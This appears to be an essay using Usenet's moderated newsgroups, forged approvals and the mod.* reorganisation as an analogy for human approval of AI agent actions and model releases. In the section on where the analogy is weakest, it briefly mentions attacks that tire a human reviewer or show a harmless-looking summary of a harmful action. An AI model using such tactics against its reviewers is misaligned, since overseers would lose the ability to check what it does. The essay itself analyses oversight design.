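# Moderated newsgroups as a model for approving AI outputs and model releases: the mod.* record and how gatekeepers fail

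## Usenet moderation and the two kinds of AI approval

Usenet is a worldwide discussion network, about a decade older than the web, on which separately owned computers copy messages to one another. In most of its discussion groups, anyone can publish a message at once. In a moderated group, each message goes first to a human moderator, and other computers distribute it only if the moderator approves. Moderators, mostly volunteers, have done this since 1983. AI developers now rely on human approval too, both before an AI program takes an individual action and before a company releases a new model. They can learn from Usenet's four-decade record what happens to manual approval as a network grows.

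### Servers without an owner

Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, graduate students at Duke University, had the idea for Usenet in 1979. Steven Bellovin, a student at the nearby University of North Carolina, wrote the first version of the software. Bellovin (2023) writes in *Netnews* that the price of telephone calls shaped much of the design. Few computers could reach one another any other way, so one machine called the next over a slow modem and sent its new messages. Duke offered to call other sites as often as they liked if they reimbursed it for the calls.

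A message on Usenet is called an article. Posting means sending an article to a newsgroup, a named heading, such as net.chess, for articles on one subject. The poster's machine stores the article and passes a copy to each neighbouring machine, which does the same for its neighbours, until the article has reached every server that carries the group. This copying is called propagation. Every article carries its own identifier, so that a machine can discard a second copy, and a running list of the machines it has passed through, so that no machine sends it back to one of them. Allbery and Lindsey's *Netnews Architecture and Protocols* (2009), a technical standard for the software, keeps the same scheme.

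"No person or group has authority over Usenet as a whole," Salzenberg (1999) wrote in *What is Usenet?*, an introduction that volunteers posted regularly for newcomers. Each administrator decides what one site will carry, and under Allbery and Lindsey's standard no server has to accept an article. In the 1980s, a few well-connected machines relayed most of the traffic. Bellovin, who belonged to the circle around their administrators, recalls in *The Early History of Usenet, Part IX* (2019) that a newsgroup they all refused would hardly have spread beyond its home region. But those administrators had no formal power, and the software could not reliably check who had sent an instruction.

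Taking an article back is much harder than sending it. A user can issue a cancel message, but it has to follow the original from server to server. In *A Chronology of Usenet Newsgroups*, Bernstein (2002) reports that he sent the opening post of his history four times by mistake. He cancelled the first three copies as fast as he could, but at least one seemed to have spread anyway. Allbery and Lindsey warn administrators that slightly poor decisions can turn into "devastating mistakes when amplified by the actions of thousands of hosts". Anyone who wanted to keep an article off Usenet had to stop it before servers began copying it.

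### Why moderation began

Bellovin had expected traffic to peak at one or two articles a day, from 100 sites at most. It passed that quickly. By Bernstein's count, the official lists held 32 groups with names beginning "net." in December 1981 and 170 less than three years later. (Bernstein worked mainly from those lists and called the result a rough draft. They are good evidence of which groups existed and who moderated them, and no evidence at all of how many articles a moderator turned down.)

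The newsgroup net.general, which was supposed to reach everybody, suffered most visibly. Schwarz (1983) explains in *Emily Post for Usenet*, a guide to network manners, that people posted so much unsuitable material there that readers began to unsubscribe. Two overflow groups, net.followup and net.misc, did not divert enough of the traffic.

Longtime users thought manners were getting worse too. On 23 December 1981 Mary Ann Horton, then posting as Mark Horton and already an influential administrator, called for a policy of discouraging offensive articles. A newsgroup for insults, net.flame, was created on 15 January 1982, and Schwarz posted the first version of his guide that November. Usenet thus tried rules of conduct before a gatekeeper, but Bernstein judges that the rules did not improve the climate enough to satisfy those complaining.

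A separate difficulty came from the ARPANET, the American defence research network, which most Usenet sites could not join. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Horton had set up a gateway that relayed ARPANET mailing lists into Usenet, and *The Early History of Usenet, Part VIII* (2019) credits those lists with giving new sites a reason to connect. To reach readers on both networks, a Usenet user normally had to mail a reply to the list's address or its moderator. The software did not require this, so people posted in the ordinary way and ARPANET readers never saw their replies. An offensive message from a Usenet user could also lead a list's owner to shut the gateway. Henry Spencer, a veteran administrator quoted in Living Internet's *Early Usenet Newsgroup Hierarchies History*, remembered ARPANET users complaining furiously about Usenet "bozos", and list maintainers quietly pointing out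 that the gateway also supplied most of the real content.

Moderation dealt with the split conversations almost as a side effect, because every submission had to go through one mail address. A program that forwarded everything to the right place would have done the same job, so not all of moderation's early success can be credited to the moderators' judgement of quality.

Phone bills were also a concern. Bellovin estimates that sending one program of about 120 kilobytes to a single site would have taken two hours and cost around $20. Schwarz wrote that the network existed "largely at the sufferance of large institutions who foot the bills", and advised readers to be careful about offending anyone. Accounts differ on how much this mattered. Bernstein says the people who pushed for moderation included some who feared that their bosses would discover what the calls were for. Bellovin remembers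 managers at the main relay sites who knew about Usenet and were willing to absorb the cost. In *The Early History of Usenet, Part IX*, he places the worries about budgets and scandal mostly at other sites. He was writing about a reorganisation that began in 1986, several years after the first moderated group, so the two accounts may both be right.

That first group was net.announce. It appeared in the official list in June 1983 and opened for posting on 2 September, with Horton as moderator. It was for short announcements that everyone on the network needed to read, a purpose net.general had failed to serve. Users mailed their text to an address on Horton's machine, and Horton decided whether to post it. Posted messages carried a header line marking them as approved. Moderation was still rare. In the list of 15 December 1983, Bernstein counts one moderated newsgroup of Usenet's own among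 175 groups. In the second paragraph of that month's version of the guide, Schwarz still told newcomers that no one moderates submissions, and described net.announce as the exception only further down. The larger experiment, a family of groups with names beginning "mod.", ran from 1984 to 1987.

### Gates and how they fail

A gate is a point where an item waits until someone or something approves it. For example, readers submit letters to a newspaper, but a letter is printed only if the editor picks it.

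When a moderator falls ill or resigns, the effect depends on how the gate works. A gate fails closed if nothing passes once review stops. For example, a club whose cheques need the treasurer's signature can't pay its bills while the treasurer is away. A gate fails open if everything passes, as when car park staff leave the barrier up after the attendant goes home. A moderated newsgroup fails closed by design, because an article isn't posted without approval.

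A rubber stamp is a reviewer who approves items without examining them, like a manager who signs a pile of expense claims without reading any. Review continues on paper, but the catch rate, the share of bad items reaching the reviewer that the reviewer rejects, falls towards zero. This failure can go unnoticed for a long time because the people waiting for approval get it, whereas they would soon complain if the gate had failed closed and let nothing through.

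None of these terms describes how Horton's own group ended up. When Bernstein asked about it in January 2002, the group, by then called news.announce.important, had not carried an approved post since 1996. Horton replied that she was still reading the submissions and rejecting them one by one. To a reader, the group would have looked exactly like one whose moderator had vanished.

### Output gates and release gates

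An output gate is human approval of a single AI output or action before it takes effect. One example is in Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code is an agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its original default was to ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Most such decisions are small, although a bad command can delete a week's work.

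*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines one automatic guard that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and another that refers five hundred. It argues that the second may be less safe, because by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer is tired and clicking from habit. These figures are illustrative, but real usage data is consistent with the argument. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see.

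That figure does not prove rubber-stamping. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous, and refuses 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all ten dangerous prompts or none of them, but the catch rate is 100% in the first case and zero in the second. Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that manual review can become habitual, and decided to move most of the checking to software. Mboizi (2026) dates the change to 14 August 2026 in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*.

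Some output gates let the reviewer do more than approve or reject an output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two levels of review in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. At one level the user only confirms a proposed action, and at the other the human operator can change its details or add context first. Similarly, ARPANET moderators often edited contributions and combined them into digests, while Usenet moderators normally accepted or rejected an article as it stood. The Usenet record is therefore more relevant to simple confirmation.

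A release gate is approval of a whole AI model before its developer makes it available. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, citing the risk of misuse. It published progressively larger versions over the following months and the complete model in November. OpenAI made these decisions itself, though a government can also take part in them. A developer faces perhaps a few such decisions a year, and each one covers everything people will later do with the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer has no equivalent of Usenet's cancel message to try to withdraw it.

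Human approval could become a rubber stamp at either gate, but for different reasons. At an output gate, a person could in principle read any one item, and the difficulty is the number of them. A release gate has few items, but no reviewer can examine a whole model the way a moderator reads an article. The reviewer has to rely on tests and summaries that other people prepared, and may sign off because there is too much material to check before the launch date. Moderators' queues are therefore a fairly close parallel to the output gate and a much looser one to the release gate.

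### Where the analogy is weakest

The analogy between Usenet moderators and either kind of AI reviewer could fail in several places, one of which is the reviewer's incentives. A Usenet moderator was usually a volunteer who gained nothing from any particular article going out. People who review model releases are more likely to be paid, often by the company that wants to release the model. The person who reviews an AI's outputs is commonly the user, who wants the task finished; *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user must pursue a goal through the agent and police the agent at the same time. If disinterested moderators slipped into approving articles without reading them, a reviewer with a deadline is presumably more likely to do the same. Evidence that moderators stayed careful would be less reassuring, because they had no such reason to hurry.

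The submitters differ as well. People typed the early articles from accounts at universities and research laboratories, where, as Bellovin observes, they were open to pressure from above. Schwarz attributed much of their rudeness to carelessness. An AI agent can produce requests faster than anyone can read them, and it has no department head to whom a moderator could complain. Someone may also be using the agent to attack the reviewer, a problem with which the moderators of 1983 had little experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks that would wear down a human reviewer or show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

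The largest difference is probably in how much harm a mistake can do. When a moderator let a bad article through, readers were annoyed, a few sites paid to transmit it, and at worst an employer took offence. A group could run for years with a moderator who caught only some of the bad articles, and its readers would still call it a success. The same miss rate would be unacceptable if a mistake could let an agent delete a company's records or a model help someone build a weapon, so a newsgroup's success is weak evidence that the same kind of review would be good enough for AI. Evidence that moderators were overloaded applies better to AI, since reading takes time whatever is at stake, although a reviewer who knows that a mistake could be dangerous may stay attentive for longer than one who is sorting announcements.

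## How a moderated newsgroup separates submission from distribution

In a moderated newsgroup, servers start copying an article only when the moderator posts it with an "Approved:" header. Headers are the labelled lines, such as "From:" and "Subject:", that come before an article's text. This control works only while separately owned servers reject articles without an "Approved:" header.

### The path of one article

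The newsgroup comp.os.plan9, for users of an operating system called Plan 9, is a current example. Anthony Sorace and Dan Cross became its moderators in January 2025, according to the Big-8 Management Board's *MODERATOR FOUND* (2025). The board is a volunteer body that looks after the list of newsgroups in eight large families, including comp, sci and rec. An article for the group takes this route:

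1. A user writes the article and posts it in the same way as to any other group.
2. The user's news server looks up comp.os.plan9 in its list of groups, where a flag marks the group as moderated. The article has no Approved line.
3. The server therefore mails the article instead of publishing it. It makes the address from the group's name by changing the dots to hyphens and adding a fixed ending, which gives comp-os-plan9@moderators.isc.org.
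4. A relay, which is a mail server that handles submissions for many groups, looks up the moderators' current address and forwards the article there.
5. Sorace or Cross decides whether to approve the article. If so, the moderator adds an Approved line and posts the article to a news server.
6. That server finds the line and accepts the article. Its neighbours do the same, and the article spreads like any other.

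The board sets out these steps in *Moderated Newsgroups* and, in more technical detail, in *Moderation relays*. RFC 5537, the standard by Allbery and Lindsey, makes the most important ones compulsory. The first server to receive an unapproved article must either forward it to the moderator or reject it. A server that stores articles for readers must refuse an unapproved article for any group it lists as moderated. A server that only passes articles along may also refuse unapproved ones, but it doesn't have to keep a list of moderated groups. The standard lets moderators use any criteria and edit the text, although it recommends changing as little as possible.

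Each group thus has two addresses. Any server can work out the first from the group's name, and only the relays need the second, which is the moderators' real mailbox. New moderators send their address to the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), the non-profit organisation that keeps the official list, and the servers where users post need no changes. The list also settles who is in charge, because whoever controls the submission address controls the group, as the Big-8 Management Board observes.

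### From a name to a flag

The mod.* groups began without most of this machinery. *USENET Version B Installation* (Glickman, Horton and Adams, 1984) describes version 2.10.2 of B News, the dominant Usenet software of the time, which flagged a newsgroup "y" if users could post there and "n" if they could not. It had no flag for a moderated group, so people had to recognize one by its "mod." prefix and act on that information themselves.

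To submit an article to a mod group, a reader had to find the moderator's address and mail the article by hand. In June 1986, *List of Active Newsgroups* (Spafford, 1986) still described this as the only way to post to a mod group. Spafford listed the addresses in a separate article. The groups net.announce and net.announce.newusers were also moderated, although their names lacked the mod prefix.

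Sites that ran notes, a rival program from the University of Illinois, had automatic submission earlier. Salz (1985), in *changes to notes*, published a modification that turned any attempt to write in a moderated group into mail to the moderator. Users could still bypass the moderator by copying an existing note into the group, unless the administrator also turned off write permission.

B News caught up in October 1986 with version 2.11. In the new edition of the installation guide, Glickman, Horton and Adams (1986) describe a third flag, "m", which made the software mail an article to the moderator automatically. The administrator of an ordinary site didn't need to know who the moderator was. The administrator entered the mail route to a well-connected "backbone" machine in a file called mailpaths, and that machine forwarded submissions to the moderator. An article for comp.sources.unix,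 for example, went to the address comp-sources-unix on a machine named seismo. When a group changed moderators, only the records on the backbone machines had to change.

Each administrator still had to set this up correctly. The guide warned that the sample routes supplied with the software were "almost certainly wrong". Jeff Siegal was installing the new version at MIT and could not find a list of suitable machines in the package, so he asked for one in *News 2.11 (Really: Where is a List of Backbones)* (1986). Gene Spafford replied two days later with three names and promised to post more information.

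Once a flag marked a group as moderated, its name no longer needed to show this. The name comp.sources.unix already followed the Great Renaming, the reorganisation that put moderated groups alongside unmoderated ones on related subjects.

*Standard for Interchange of USENET Messages* (RFC 1036; Horton and Adams, 1987) documents the format that version 2.11 used. It requires every article in a moderated group to have an Approved line, where the moderator should put a mail address. A message that creates or removes a newsgroup should also have no effect without an Approved line. Neither this standard nor its 2009 successor tells servers to verify that the person named in the line approved the message.

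### Wrong flags and lost mail

Every server has its own copy of the flag, and the copies can differ. If the user's server wrongly lists a group as unmoderated, it publishes the article immediately instead of sending it to the moderator. The author can read it there and has no reason to suspect a problem. Most servers with the correct flag discard the article, so few other readers see it. According to the Big-8 Management Board, a few servers forward it to the moderator instead, sometimes late or under a new identifier, and the moderator may then receive several copies of it.

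Replies go astray too, because an approved article reaches both correctly and wrongly configured servers. If a reader on a wrongly configured server replies, the reply goes out without approval and may never reach the person who wrote the article.

Adding moderation to an existing group is therefore very hard. The board's *Changing the Moderation Status of Existing Groups* calls it "practically impossible", partly because many news providers would not change the flag and their customers would keep seeing an unmoderated version. Past attempts also caused a lot of resentment. The board recommends leaving the old group alone and creating a moderated one beside it.

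Even with a correct flag, the mail may not arrive. An e-mail has an envelope with a return address, and many mail systems discard a message if the domain in that address does not exist. A badly configured news server can put such an address on every submission it sends. An administrator of one relay told the board that 99.9% of submissions did not have this problem. The figure comes from one person and covers only one fault, but it suggests that ordinary submissions usually got at least as far as the relay.

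The moderator's mailbox is another weak spot. McKeon (1996), in *Moderated Newsgroups FAQ*, a guide for users and prospective moderators, calls anything the single address relies on "a possible single point of failure", but adds that most breakdowns are short. A user whose server doesn't forward articles properly can mail the submission by hand, as in 1986. Some moderators might prefer this anyway, and a chapter of Kent Landfield's *Netnews Moderators Handbook*, *How the moderation process works technically*, suggests encouraging it because people usually learn of a mail failure sooner than a news failure.

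When an article doesn't appear, its author often can't tell whether the moderator rejected it or never saw it. Moderators don't always send rejection notes, and they can't send one to an author who used a fake address. McKeon advised authors to check the dates of recent articles in the group to see whether the moderator was approving anything, wait a few days, and then resend the article.

### What an Approved line proves

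Even when every flag and address is right, a server checks only that an Approved line exists, not what it contains. Landfield's handbook chapter still tells moderators to put their own address there, so that others will know who approved an article if something goes wrong. The address doesn't prove who approved the article, though, because a forger can type it too.

One exception was a Novell news server that compared the address in the Approved line with the moderator's and mailed the article to the moderator if the two did not match. This would have caught a careless forger, but the right address could be copied from any article that the moderator had signed as the handbook recommends.

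A more common defence is to let only selected users add the line, and the board's *Moderator Vacancy Investigations* reports that most servers now do this. But only the server where the article enters Usenet checks who added the line. Servers further along accept it as it stands, so a forger needs only to find or run one server without the restriction.

The same problem affects cross-posts, which are single articles addressed to several newsgroups. If an unapproved cross-post names more than one moderated group, the user's server normally sends it to the moderator of the first one listed. Suppose an article lists a moderated chemistry group first and a moderated physics group second. Once the chemistry moderator approves it and adds the usual approval line, servers accept the article in both groups, and the physics moderator first sees it when everyone else does.

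Allbery and Lindsey give moderators a procedure to prevent this. The chemistry moderator should note the approval and pass the article to the physics moderator, who adds the Approved line only if no other moderated group still has to approve it. The last moderator vouches that the others approved the article. Servers cannot check this, so the procedure depends on every moderator knowing and following it.

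If the first moderator rejects a cross-post, it normally appears in none of the listed groups, including any unmoderated ones. The author would have to post it to those separately.

People sometimes use the gap on purpose. When a group's moderator seems to have disappeared, the Big-8 Management Board cross-posts a notice to the group, and the notice appears without that moderator's approval. A stricter system would need another way for the board to post the notice.

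### Forged approvals and the PGP Moose

Advertisers discovered they could write an Approved line too. In February 1995 Lars Wirzenius, the moderator of comp.os.linux.announce, told readers in *SPAM* (1995) that a forged advertisement had bypassed him. He believed the sender had posted a separate copy to every group on Usenet. His notice carried an ordinary Approved line, which gave readers no better proof of its origin than the advertisement had.

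Greg Rose, a programmer in Australia, tried to solve the problem with digital signatures. Rose (1995) announced his software, the PGP Moose, that October. It relied on PGP, an encryption program by Phil Zimmermann. A moderator uses a secret key to calculate a signature from an article, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if someone changes the signed text or signs with a different key.

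In Rose's *The PGP Moose* (1996), the signature covers the author, subject, article identifier, list of newsgroups, and text, excluding blank lines. The software first allows for small changes that news systems often make, such as adding a character before a line that starts with "From". The moderator's program then puts the signature in a new header. At a few participating sites, another program checks every article that arrives in a registered group. If an article fails, the program notifies the moderator and can automatically send a cancel message.

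The software also improved the handling of cross-posts by checking for a separate approval for each moderated group. If one was missing, it moved that group to the front of the list so that the news system would send the article there next. Later moderators could not edit the text, because a change would invalidate the signatures already on it.

Cryptography could not establish that a key belonged to the right person. Someone could create a key in a moderator's name, register it, and take over the group. Rose wanted each moderator to prove their identity through people the checking site already trusted. He once called a university switchboard, asked for the moderator, and checked the key over the phone.

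The PGP Moose could therefore detect a forged approval, or a change to an approved article, in groups that had registered, but it didn't stop the article from going out. Rose called this "morning after" protection: a knowledgeable person could still send spam, but the cancel message would soon follow. He chose this design so that nobody would have to modify the news software. This meant that readers might see a forged article before it disappeared.

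Rose also found ways to abuse the system. Someone could save a properly signed article and repost it every few days to embarrass its author. An attacker could add offensive headers that the signature did not cover. Anyone able to alter a genuine article on its way between servers could damage it so that the PGP Moose would cancel it.

Checking each signature before accepting an article would have been better. In an August 1996 exchange, *Integrating PGP 3.0 Library with INN*, Igor Chudov proposed building the check into INN, a widely used news server program. Adam Shostack replied that sites carrying all of Usenet did not have enough processing power. Chudov thought that short keys would keep the computation small. In *Filters*, Allbery (2000) called the idea interesting but knew of no filter that did it. He said that for groups confined to his own site, administrators tracked down forgers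 and had "long talks with them".

Other administrators relied on similar pressure. In the 1999 exchange *I've not understood moderator's work*, one of them explained that people would cancel a forged article and complain to the sender's internet provider. If the provider did nothing, other sites could block its users' articles, a boycott known as the "Usenet death penalty".

None of this ended the forgeries. Christensen (2004), in *Forged postings to various newsgroups*, warned readers of a Mathematica newsgroup that an attacker was sending articles with false approvals to many newsgroups. The following year, a forged article appeared in comp.dcom.telecom, and a reader asked whether the group was moderated. Bergman (2005) replied that it was, but that almost no server checked whether an approval was genuine. He advised the moderator not to bother with a cancel message, because forged cancel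 messages had become common. This was also a problem for the PGP Moose, whose main remedy was cancelling.

These individual complaints show that the weakness remained usable for at least ten years after a moderator had publicly reported it, though not what share of articles had forged approvals. Signing also survived in places. The Big-8 Management Board's *Minutes/2025-06-27* (2025) record a new signing key for the moderated group news.groups.proposals. The board planned to sign approved articles with both the old and new keys for at least six months to give people time to switch.

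### Tying an approval to an item

An ordinary Approved line doesn't prove who added it or what they approved. An approval is useful only if the system receiving it can check, before the item takes effect, who gave it and exactly what they approved. Each approval should also count only once, or an old one can let an item through again.

At an output gate, the user's approval should apply only to the exact command shown on the screen. If the agent then adds another folder to a delete command, the program should treat the changed command as a new request. At a release gate, the approval should identify the version of the model that the reviewers considered. Otherwise, a developer could test one version, train it further, and release the result under the earlier approval.

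Signing does not prevent rubber-stamping: a moderator who signs a hundred unread articles produces a hundred valid signatures.

An AI company is better placed than Usenet was to check approvals before acting on them. If the same company writes both the approval prompt and the program that carries out commands, it can block every command that lacks a valid approval. Nobody could impose such a rule on all of Usenet's servers. The Big-8 Management Board offers only a "wild guess" about why nobody fixes the holes in Usenet's system, which is that the work wouldn't be worth it.

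But having many owners also protected Usenet. When one badly configured server published an unapproved article, most of the others dropped it. An AI agent may have only one permission setting between a proposed command and a user's files, and if that setting is wrong, there may be no second system to stop the command.

The table gives the closest counterpart of each part of the newsgroup gate.

| Moderated newsgroup | Output gate | Release gate |
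|---|---|---|
| Article that a user submits | Output or action that an AI program proposes | Model that a developer wants to release |
| Flag marking the group as moderated | Setting for which actions need approval | Company policy or law on which models need approval |
| Submission address and relay | Prompt that presents the action to a person | Process that brings the model and its test results to the decision-makers |
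| Moderator | User or human operator | Company officials, sometimes with a government |
| Approved line | Record of the person's approval | Formal release decision |
| Servers that refuse unapproved articles | Program that blocks unapproved actions | Controls on opening the service or publishing the weights |
| One approval accepted in several groups | One approval reused for other commands | One approval reused for later versions |
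| Propagation | The output or action takes effect | People start using the model |
| Cancel message | Undoing the action, where possible | Closing the service; no equivalent for published weights |

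## What happened to the mod.* groups between 1984 and 1987

The mod.* family grew from 13 moderated groups in January 1985 to 64 in September 1986. By May 1987 it no longer existed, but nearly two-thirds of the groups had kept their moderators and only changed their names. Bernstein's chronology is the fullest record. It follows each group through the lists of newsgroups and moderators that Gene Spafford, an administrator at Georgia Tech, posted about twice a month.

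### From 13 groups to 64

The first mod.* group was mod.ber. Its moderator, Brian Redman, whose login name was "ber", summarised discussions from other groups for people who had no time to follow them. The group lasted about nine months. The list of 15 October 1984 included ten more groups, on subjects from Unix and technical standards to films, music and single life.

The number of moderated mod.* groups grew slowly for the next year, then jumped from 16 to 39 in the list of 1 November 1985. Few of the added groups were new discussions. Erik Fair had proposed moving the fa.* groups, which carried ARPANET mailing lists, into mod.* and adding other ARPANET lists that Usenet had not carried.

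A mailing list could therefore become a "moderated" newsgroup without anyone reviewing its messages. Bernstein looked at 13 of the old fa.* lists and judged that only seven had had a moderator. The rest, including the lists on VAX computers and on the internet protocols TCP and IP, had let subscribers write to one another directly. Spafford himself said in June 1986 that mod groups "are moderated or are monitored mailing lists". This conversion of mailing lists supplied 23 of the 51 groups added between January 1985 and September 1986, so the growth in mod.* overstates the growth in reviewing.

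Even so, the people who decided on new groups clearly favoured moderation. Of the 31 groups that the official list gained in 1984, 14 were moderated. Over the next two years, the number of moderated groups rose by 46 and the number of other groups fell by 7, so the whole list grew by 39.

### What the backbone administrators wanted

Those people were mostly the administrators of the backbone, Usenet's main relay machines. As Bumgarner explains in *The Great Renaming FAQ*, a history compiled largely from participants' recollections, a backbone administrator agreed to carry all the traffic and pass it on promptly. Other sites might wait until night, when their computers were less busy. Almost all the news from the West Coast went through ihnp4, an AT&T machine in Illinois. When it failed, articles arrived very late or expired before anyone could send them on.

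Users called these administrators the Backbone Cabal. Critics worried that a small group of male computer experts in their twenties and thirties was making decisions for everyone. The administrators and their friends liked to answer with a "golden rule" that whoever has the gold makes the rules, meaning that they could refuse to pay for transmitting groups they disliked. One participant, Matthew Wiener, remembered them as "quite reasonable about the whole thing".

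In mid-1985 Spafford organised a mailing list, mostly of backbone administrators, to discuss what should come after Usenet. Few of them expected Usenet to survive its growth, because telephone bills were rising with the traffic. According to Bernstein, they agreed almost unanimously that any future network would have to be entirely moderated.

Nobody had shown that every group could be moderated. In August 1985 Usenet had 177 open net.* groups, and only 16 mod.* groups had a named moderator. Moderating them all would have required volunteers for roughly ten times as many groups as already had one, and nobody had volunteered for mod.rec, which was already on Spafford's list. The administrators knew what it cost to transmit articles, but most of them had no experience of reviewing other people's articles every day. Their agreement is good evidence that they were worried about money, but much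 weaker evidence that universal moderation would have worked. The proposed network was never built.

Bernstein's 2002 account, in which the backbone administrators took full control of newsgroup creation during 1985, also needs some caution. In *Pointer*, a guide to his later work, Bernstein (2003) reported that Jim Riley, who had studied the early votes on new groups, strongly disagreed with parts of his account of 1984 to 1987. Riley had used many posts from net.news.group, where users argued about new groups, and Bernstein had hardly looked at them. Bernstein had not had time to settle the question, but conceded that "the balance of evidence is certainly on his side". The disagreement makes it less certain that a small circle imposed moderation on everyone else, though it doesn't affect the names and dates in Spafford's lists.

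### The Great Renaming

By 1986 the administrators were looking for another way to limit costs. Rick Adams ran seismo, a machine at the Center for Seismic Studies in Virginia that was the only Usenet link between the United States and Europe. European sites refused to pay for groups such as net.religion and net.flame. These groups were awkward to separate from the rest because nearly every open group's name began with "net.", whatever its subject.

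Adams proposed putting the most quarrelsome groups under a new heading, "talk", so that an administrator could leave all of them out of a feed by adding "!talk" to one configuration file. Bumgarner writes that Adams had to threaten to leave Usenet before people paid attention. The backbone administrators then worked out a complete reorganisation, the Great Renaming, which sorted Usenet into seven families: comp, misc, news, rec, sci, soc and talk.

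The administrators began by renaming the open groups. The first new names appeared in Spafford's list of 1 September 1986, and by mid-December only five net.* groups were left. The moderated groups came next. B News 2.11 had removed the need to keep them in a separate family, and in December the administrators tried out a moderated group, news.lists, under one of the new headings.

In February 1987 Adams, who was urging the other administrators to break up mod.*, told them that 98% of the people at a Usenet gathering had agreed to it. The figure covers only those in the room. Most of the surviving mod.* names last appeared in the list of 1 April 1987, and a month later Spafford was listing them as obsolete.

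### The fate of 74 names

Bernstein's chronology has entries for 74 mod.* groups. Sorting them by what happened to each gives the following count.

| What happened | Groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Took a new name outside mod.*, apparently still moderated | 49 | mod.risks became comp.risks; mod.compilers became comp.compilers |
| Became or joined an open group | 17 | mod.movies joined rec.arts.movies; mod.computers.vax became comp.os.vms |
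| Closed | 5 | mod.ber, mod.general, mod.singles, mod.map.news, mod.map.uucp |
| Changed name or split within mod.* | 3 | mod.unix became mod.os.unix |

The count of 49 moderated groups is probably a little high. Bernstein's entry for mod.amiga lists its new name, comp.sys.amiga, without marking it as unmoderated, but his summary of the November 1986 list shows that it was. Two others, comp.protocols.appletalk and sci.philosophy.tech, seem to have been unmoderated by June 1987. That would leave 46 groups with a moderator and 20 without.

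Four of the 17 groups never had a named moderator, so 17 is not a count of moderators who failed. One of the four, mod.test, was for trying out the software. The other three, mod.computers, mod.rec and mod.religion, were general headings above more specific groups such as mod.rec.guns.

Seven more were computing groups from the large batch of November 1985. They included the VAX and TCP/IP groups, whose mailing lists had no moderator before joining mod.*. Making them open groups on Usenet may have changed very little for their readers.

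The remaining six groups covered films, music, gay issues, law, magazines and philosophy, and each had an open net.* group on the same subject. During the renaming, the administrators merged each pair into one open group, which ended moderation for all six. Bernstein suggests that groups like these were inactive or duplicated others. The duplication is clear from the names, but the lists have no article counts to show how active each group was.

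### Moderated groups with an open neighbour

The reason for removal is recorded for one group, mod.singles. Chuq Von Rospach started it in October 1984 as a moderated version of net.singles. People who wanted to write about single life could send him an article and wait, or post it in net.singles at once. By mid-June 1985 he had removed mod.singles for lack of traffic. A similar group, mod.general, offered a moderated version of net.general that August and was gone by mid-October.

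Bernstein is the only source for what happened to mod.singles, and he gives it one line, without explaining why people stayed away. They may have disliked waiting for approval, feared rejection, or gone where their friends already were. A new unmoderated group might have found it just as hard to draw people away from net.singles.

Other moderated groups did well alongside open ones. The ARPANET digest on artificial intelligence became comp.ai.digest and ran alongside the open comp.ai, and digests on graphics, the Macintosh and the IBM PC also had open counterparts. These digests already had readers and contributors on another network, so they did not have to draw people away from a Usenet group.

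Moderation fared better with source code than with single life. The group mod.sources, for free programs, opened in the same month as mod.singles and competed with the open net.sources. It survived as comp.sources.unix and was joined by groups for games, documentation, and Amiga and Macintosh programs. By June 1987 the new comp.sources family had no open group for posting complete programs. This is probably because readers gain more from having someone check a program than a remark about dating. A program that arrives incomplete or won't compile is useless, and programs were expensive to send at the time.

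Religion is harder to fit into this explanation. The group mod.religion.christian appeared in September 1986, and within about six weeks the open net.religion.christian was no longer on the list. Bernstein thinks this may have been the first time a moderated group replaced an open one outright. Contributors who preferred to post without approval no longer had a Christian group for it, although they could still use the general talk.religion.misc.

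Users of AI agents often have a choice like the one between mod.singles and net.singles, because the same program offers one mode that asks for approval and another that asks less often or not at all. If most work moves to the second mode, the few requests that still reach a person may get careful attention, and the approval process will seem to work well. The mod.singles case is a reason to ask how much work goes through approval, as well as how well the reviewer handles it. It can't show how many users would choose the faster mode, since deleting the wrong files is far more serious than a bad post about dating.

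### Who was in charge, and for how long

At least 14 of the mod.* groups changed their named moderator before the family ended. Turnover was quickest in mod.computers.sun, for users of Sun workstations, which had three moderators in 17 months. Within three months, Mike Caplinger was no longer the named moderator. Scott Alexander then held the role until September 1986, and Vicki Riffle held it until the group became comp.sys.sun. mod.sources changed moderators only once. John Nelson ran it from its opening until June 1986, when Rich Salz, who had earlier written the automatic submission feature for the notes program, took over.

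Whether that is a lot of turnover depends on how long the groups existed. Together, they had named moderators for about 87 years. Moderators changed 15 or 16 times, depending on how one reads a confused entry for mod.politics, or about once every five and a half years. But the average group had a named moderator for only about 15 months before the mod.* family broke up. Most groups never had to replace anyone, so the mod.* years can't show whether a newsgroup could find a second moderator or keep finding new ones after that.

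The lists make changes of moderator look smooth, because whenever one name disappeared, a successor's took its place in the next surviving list. This may only reflect how Spafford kept the lists. If he left the old name in place until he had a new one, a group could go without a working moderator for months and still appear to have one.

At least one former moderator's name seems to have stayed on the list of moderators too long. Spafford listed James Armstrong as moderator of mod.politics until July 1986, although JoSH Hall had been listed for a group of the same name since the previous November. Bernstein suspects an editing error and guesses that Armstrong had already stepped down. Similarly, mod.legal stayed on the list of moderators for months after it had disappeared from the list of newsgroups.

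Vacancies are easier to see when a group is new. mod.std, for discussing technical standards, had no moderator for its first six months, and anyone interested was told to contact Mary Ann Horton. She eventually took the job. mod.os, for discussing operating systems, opened in January 1986 and had no moderator for about six weeks.

Some moderators ran several groups. In the summer of 1986 Horton was responsible for mod.announce, mod.map and mod.std. Salz, who already moderated mod.sources, took on mod.sources.games that September and had handed it to Bill Randle by the following April. If someone like Horton or Salz had fallen ill, more than one group could have stopped at once. The lists can't show whether this happened, because they record who had the job, not whether that person was doing it.

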